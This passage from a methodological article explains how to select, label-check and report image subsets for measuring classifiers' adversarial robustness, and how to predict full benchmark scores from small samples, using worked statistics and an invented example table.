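The benchmark also could not show which model is better. The 72 models would all tie at zero, and a new model that scored 30% might fail on other images that the benchmark leaves out. ImageNet-v2, by contrast, ranks the tested models almost exactly as ImageNet does, because the selection of its images did not depend on any model's answers and the models have similar strengths. But it gives an inaccurate estimate of how much accuracy models lose on new photographs of the same quality.

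## How to build and report a subset that supports its claims

Researchers can avoid most of the errors described so far by working in a fixed order. They first state the claim and draw a random reference sample. They then select images with one set of models and attacks, test with a different set, check labels by hand, and report every group of images with its share of the pool.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 photographs and two new classifiers, C and D. It wants to know which one has the higher robust accuracy on photographs like these at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, and which photographs the classifiers fail on.

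### Stating the claim

Before running any attack, the laboratory writes down both questions, the budget, the models and the number of images it will use. This prevents it from trying several subsets and then reporting the one with the most striking result.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) shows how much can depend on such a choice, although its test items are computer tasks for AI agents, not images. It uses a small subset of tasks from the OSWorld benchmark to estimate a model's score on the full set. With 50 tasks, the estimates for models not used to select the tasks were off by 2.16 points on average, compared with 4.02 for a randomised baseline. The error was 4.36 points with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51. Adding or removing one task should hardly matter, so the low error at 50 is probably partly luck.

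### A random reference sample

The laboratory then draws 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs at random and sets them aside as a reference. If a filter removes some kinds of image completely, reweighting cannot restore them, but this sample still contains them in roughly their true proportion. Using the sample means attacking 1,000 more images for every model tested, most of them unremarkable. A score on this sample has a standard error of at most 1.5 points (arithmetic). Drawing more photographs would lower that error and, unlike trimming by $Q$, would not change the pool.

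A fixed random sample can also replace the filter altogether. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, set up public rankings in which every model faces the same attacks at the same budget, which is 4/255 for ImageNet. According to Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for robust vision models, RobustBench supplies 5,000 images sampled from the ImageNet validation set. If the sampling was random, the standard error of a robust accuracy is at most

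$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{5000}}=0.0071,$$

or about 0.7 points.

That figure covers only the choice of images, not whether the attack was strong enough. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. The developers of one defence had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured 18.5% with AutoAttack, and 7.4% after restarting its last attack 30 times. They now flag a result as unreliable if that last attack, the only one that doesn't use gradients, lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

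Five thousand images are also too few to support claims about single classes. Each ImageNet class gets five images on average, so the standard error of its accuracy can reach 22 percentage points (√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22). Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between classes on CIFAR-10, but a sample this small could not show the same for individual ImageNet classes.

### Comparing two models on the same images

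The difference between two models is usually more certain than a calculation from their separate standard errors would suggest, provided both models saw the same images. An image that both get right, or both get wrong, adds nothing to the difference. If exactly one model is right on a share $q$ of the images, and the scores differ by $d$, the standard error of the difference on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{n}}.$$

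The two ResNet-50 networks in the study of natural jammers disagreed in this sense on 7,142 of the 50,000 validation images, or 14.3%, and their accuracies differed by 5.7 points. The calculated standard error of that difference would be 0.53 points if both networks were tested on the same random sample of 5,000 images, and 0.88 points if each were tested on a separate random sample of 5,000.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain the gain by dividing the sampling error into two parts. One part is specific to each model. The other is common to all of them, because a random sample may happen to be slightly easier or harder than the whole benchmark. For a sample of $k$ items out of $N$, the average error of $M$ models has a standard deviation of

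$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{N-k}{k(N-1)}}\,\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one model's results over the items and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' results. As $M$ grows, the term $(1-\rho)/M$ disappears but $\rho$ remains. Testing more models therefore does not average the common error away. With 5,000 of 50,000 images, scores near 50% and a correlation of 0.64 (that of the two ResNet-50s on unaltered images), it is about half a point. All scores on a fixed sample could be half a point too high, and the differences between them would barely change.

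Small differences in accuracy still need care. Mao and colleagues report robust accuracies of 47.42% and 46.76% for two adversarially trained transformers, Swin-B and Swin-S. That is a difference of 33 images out of 5,000. It exceeds the usual 95% margin of error only if exactly one network is correct on fewer than about 280 images, or 5.7% (calculated here). Anyone with the per-image results could check this in seconds, which is a good reason to publish them.

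Testing two models on the same images does not make the comparison more precise if the models tend to fail on different images. The extreme case is a subset that keeps only the images that exactly one of the two models gets right. If each model scores 50% on that subset, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.4 times as large as it would be with separate samples of the same size.

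### Separate models for selecting and testing

The laboratory now sorts the photographs with four selecting networks, using two architectures with two random starts each. It runs PGD against each network on all 10,000 photographs. Photographs that all four networks still classify correctly form the robust group, those that all four misclassify form the non-robust group, and the rest form a mixed group. C and D have other architectures and are not used for sorting. The laboratory will test them with AutoAttack, which contains improved versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds.

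Holding C and D out of selection avoids the automatic score of 100% or 0% that a model gets on a subset it was used to select. Using two random starts makes it less likely that flaws in a single training run determine which photographs count as robust. The second attack identifies photographs that withstood the first only because it was weak.

The best evidence for holding out models still comes from the robust Flickr photographs, which lost about half their robustness on held-out networks. Holding out models requires 40,000 attacks before the test begins, and it leaves four networks that the laboratory can no longer rank fairly on any one group.

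When many models are available, the split needs a rule. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) uses 40 ImageNet classifiers, each from a different family of architectures. It sorts them by ImageNet accuracy into 20 pairs of neighbours and splits each pair between the two halves at random. Both halves therefore contain weak and strong models in the same proportions, and no family appears in both. One half is used for selection and the other only for measurement. The same splitting rule would have suited the 17 adversarially trained models in the study of natural jammers.

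Such a split tests whether a result carries over to other models of similar strength. Testing whether it holds for a model stronger than any used to select the subset requires a split by strength or by release date.

### Checking labels in every group

The laboratory draws 500 photographs at random from each of the three groups. People check the labels of these photographs and of the reference sample without knowing which group a photograph came from or what any model predicted.

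This step keeps wrong labels from being counted as model failures. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found that most of the images that 66 networks all got wrong were mislabeled. But checking only the failures would create a new bias, because it would remove mislabeled images from one group and leave them in the others. The robust group should have few wrong labels, but the laboratory can only confirm this by checking that group too.

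The group samples and the reference sample overlap, and together they contain about 2,350 different photographs. Trained people took a median of 26 seconds to label an ImageNet image from scratch. At that rate, one person would need about 17 hours for the samples, compared with 72 hours for all 10,000 photographs. Confirming a given label is probably faster.

### Reporting every group

The results in the table are invented. Robust accuracy is measured only on correctly labelled photographs. Model A is one of the four networks attacked with PGD to select the subset, while models C and D are attacked with AutoAttack.

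| Group | Photographs | Retention rate | Wrong labels | A (selecting) | C (held-out) | D (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 4,000 | 40% | 1% | 100% | 90% | 84% |
| Mixed | 2,000 | 20% | 3% | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Non-robust | 4,000 | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| **Weighted estimate** | 9,500 correctly labelled | | | 53.9% | 51.5% | 53.8% |

To estimate a score for the pool, the laboratory first removes the estimated number of wrong labels from each group, which leaves 3,960, 1,940 and 3,600 photographs. It then weights each group by its size. For C, this gives

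$$\frac{3960\times0.90+1940\times0.50+3600\times0.10}{9500}=0.515.$$

A paper that reported only the robust group would put C ahead by 6 points, and one that reported only the non-robust group would put D ahead by 10. On the whole pool, D leads by 2.3 points. Reporting every group prevents this kind of reversal and requires little more than a longer table, because the laboratory already has the group sizes.

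The selection produced A's scores of 100% and 0%, but not its score for the pool, because the laboratory has discarded no group. The pool score is still not comparable with the other two, since A faced a weaker attack.

Testing equal numbers from each group also makes the estimate more precise. C's score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 for a random sample of 1,500 photographs from the same pool. C does about equally well on most photographs in the robust group and equally badly on most in the non-robust group, so fixing the number from each group reduces sampling variation.

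If exactly one of C and D is right on 14% of the robust photographs, 35% of the mixed ones and 18% of the non-robust ones, the standard error of their difference is about 1.1 points. D's lead is then just over two standard errors, so D is probably better on such photographs, but the lead could be almost zero in another sample.

The laboratory can use the reference sample to check these steps. C's score on it should be within about 3.5 points of the weighted estimate 95% of the time. If C scored 58% there instead of about 51%, the laboratory should look for a mistake, such as a group sample picked by eye or a wrong group size.

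### Small test sets that predict a full score

The laboratory's weighted estimate still requires thousands of attacks for each model. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to predict a full score from 100 images or fewer. With so few images, the choice of images and the source of the weights matter much more.

Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) did this for ImageNet in *DISCO*. They took 400 pretrained classifiers and used those from before April 2023, about seven eighths of the total, as source models and the newer ones as targets. They then selected the 100 validation images with the highest predictive diversity score. To score an image, they took the highest probability that any source model gave each class and added up these maximums. The score is high when different models are confident of different classes. Finally, they trained a random forest to predict a model's full ImageNet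 accuracy from its outputs on the 100 images.

| Images | Prediction | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | Plain accuracy | 3.03 points | 0.652 |
| 100 at random | Random forest | 0.86 points | 0.944 |
| 100 with most disagreement | Random forest | 0.63 points | 0.969 |

The random forest accounts for about 90% of the reduction in error, and the choice of images accounts for the rest (by calculation). Plain accuracy on the 100 disputed images would not estimate ImageNet accuracy, because the selection left out the easy images. The subset is useful only together with the source models' results, which show how it relates to the full set.

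This dependence on source models is a weakness when a new model is much better than the old ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, mostly language benchmarks but also ImageNet. Each method could test a target model on only 50 items. One set of trials drew source and target models at random from the same collection, while another used the weaker half of the models as sources and the best 30% as targets.

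| Method, with 50 items | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, regression | 2.7 points | 12.8 points |
| Random sample, AIPW | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The regressions learn how results on the 50 items relate to the full score in the source models. They beat the plain average for similar models but are almost three times as far off for stronger ones. Testing more items hardly helps. With 200 items, the first regression is still off by 11.1 points on the stronger models, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt saw the same pattern on ImageNet when they trained only on models below 80% accuracy. The regression worked within that range but became much worse above it.

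The exception is AIPW, augmented inverse propensity weighting. It uses the source models to predict whether the target will be right on each item, then corrects the predictions with the target's real results on a random sample. With $g(x)$ for the predicted result and $r(x)$ for the real one, the estimate is equivalent to

$$\hat r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all}}g(x)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{tested}}\big(r(x)-g(x)\big).$$

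If the predictions are too low for a strong model, the second term measures the shortfall on the tested items and raises the estimate. Even for stronger models, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the gain was modest and almost vanished with 200 items. On ImageNet, AIPW with 50 images had a lower average error than a plain random sample of 100, but a higher error for models that behaved unlike the source models.

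The laboratory could use this method by taking $g(x)$ from the four selecting networks' results, which it already has for all 10,000 photographs, and computing the correction from the 1,000 reference photographs. The method works only because the reference sample is random.

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested models much stronger than their sources, but on MMLU, a language benchmark of multiple-choice questions. With the weaker half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets, the rank correlation fell from 0.986 to 0.892, barely above the 0.874 for plain accuracy on a random subset. They consider a gap this large unrealistic, because new models usually overlap in strength with old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt argue that people most need a benchmark when a new model may be better than all earlier ones.

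Which test is more relevant depends on how the subset will be used. A team that tracks hundreds of versions of a model during training is mostly comparing similar models, and it can spread the preparation time across them. On MMLU, Rubinstein and colleagues needed 3,284 GPU hours to prepare their method, then 0.07 hours per model instead of 8.53, so the method saves time overall once it has evaluated 389 models. It is much less suitable for supporting a claim that a new classifier has set a record, because it must then make predictions in a range of scores that the source models never reached.

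A method that keeps the plain average should be less exposed to this problem. Ling and colleagues draw many random subsets, run a few models that need little compute on them, and keep the subset on which the models' average scores best match their scores on a larger pool. On 16 multimodal benchmarks, which include images, subsets with 10% of the items had an average error of 2.61 points, slightly below the 2.94 points for ordinary random sampling. For new models from another score range, family or period, they report errors about 22% lower on average than those of competing methods.

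*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) holds out whole families of language models and finds that its best method keeps its lead, but the held-out families are not necessarily stronger than the others. *EffiEval* (2025) chooses about 5% of a benchmark without using results from a large set of models. It reports only how well the subset preserves rankings, with an average Kendall's τ above 0.9. A τ of 0.9 means that 95% of model pairs keep their order (if there are no ties), but it doesn't measure the size of the errors in the models' scores.

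### When a filtered set is the better tool

Random samples are a poor way to find rare failures. Suppose 50 of the laboratory's 10,000 photographs are clear pictures that every network confidently misclassifies. The reference sample of 1,000 would contain about five of them, so people would look at 200 photographs, on average, for each failure they find. Suppose the laboratory instead keeps the 600 photographs that all four selecting networks get wrong without an attack, and these include 40 of the 50. People would then look at only 15 photographs per failure. The filter may miss failures that only new models make, so the 40 are examples rather than a complete list.

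Filtering can also help separate two models with similar scores, because images that both models classify correctly add nothing to the difference. Meding and colleagues found that 46% of ImageNet's validation images were trivial for 11 very different networks. If two new models are also right on all of these, a researcher can draw the whole test sample from the other 54% and multiply the measured difference by 0.54 to estimate the difference on the full set. By calculation, this multiplies the standard error of the difference by about $\sqrt{0.54}$, a 27% reduction, which is the same as testing about 85% more images without filtering.

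Skipping images is justified only if the new models agree on them. Evaluators can check this by running the models on a small random sample of the skipped images. In the laboratory's example, C is 6 points ahead of D on the photographs that were robust for all four selecting networks, so skipping them would inflate D's overall lead from 2.3 points to 4.8.
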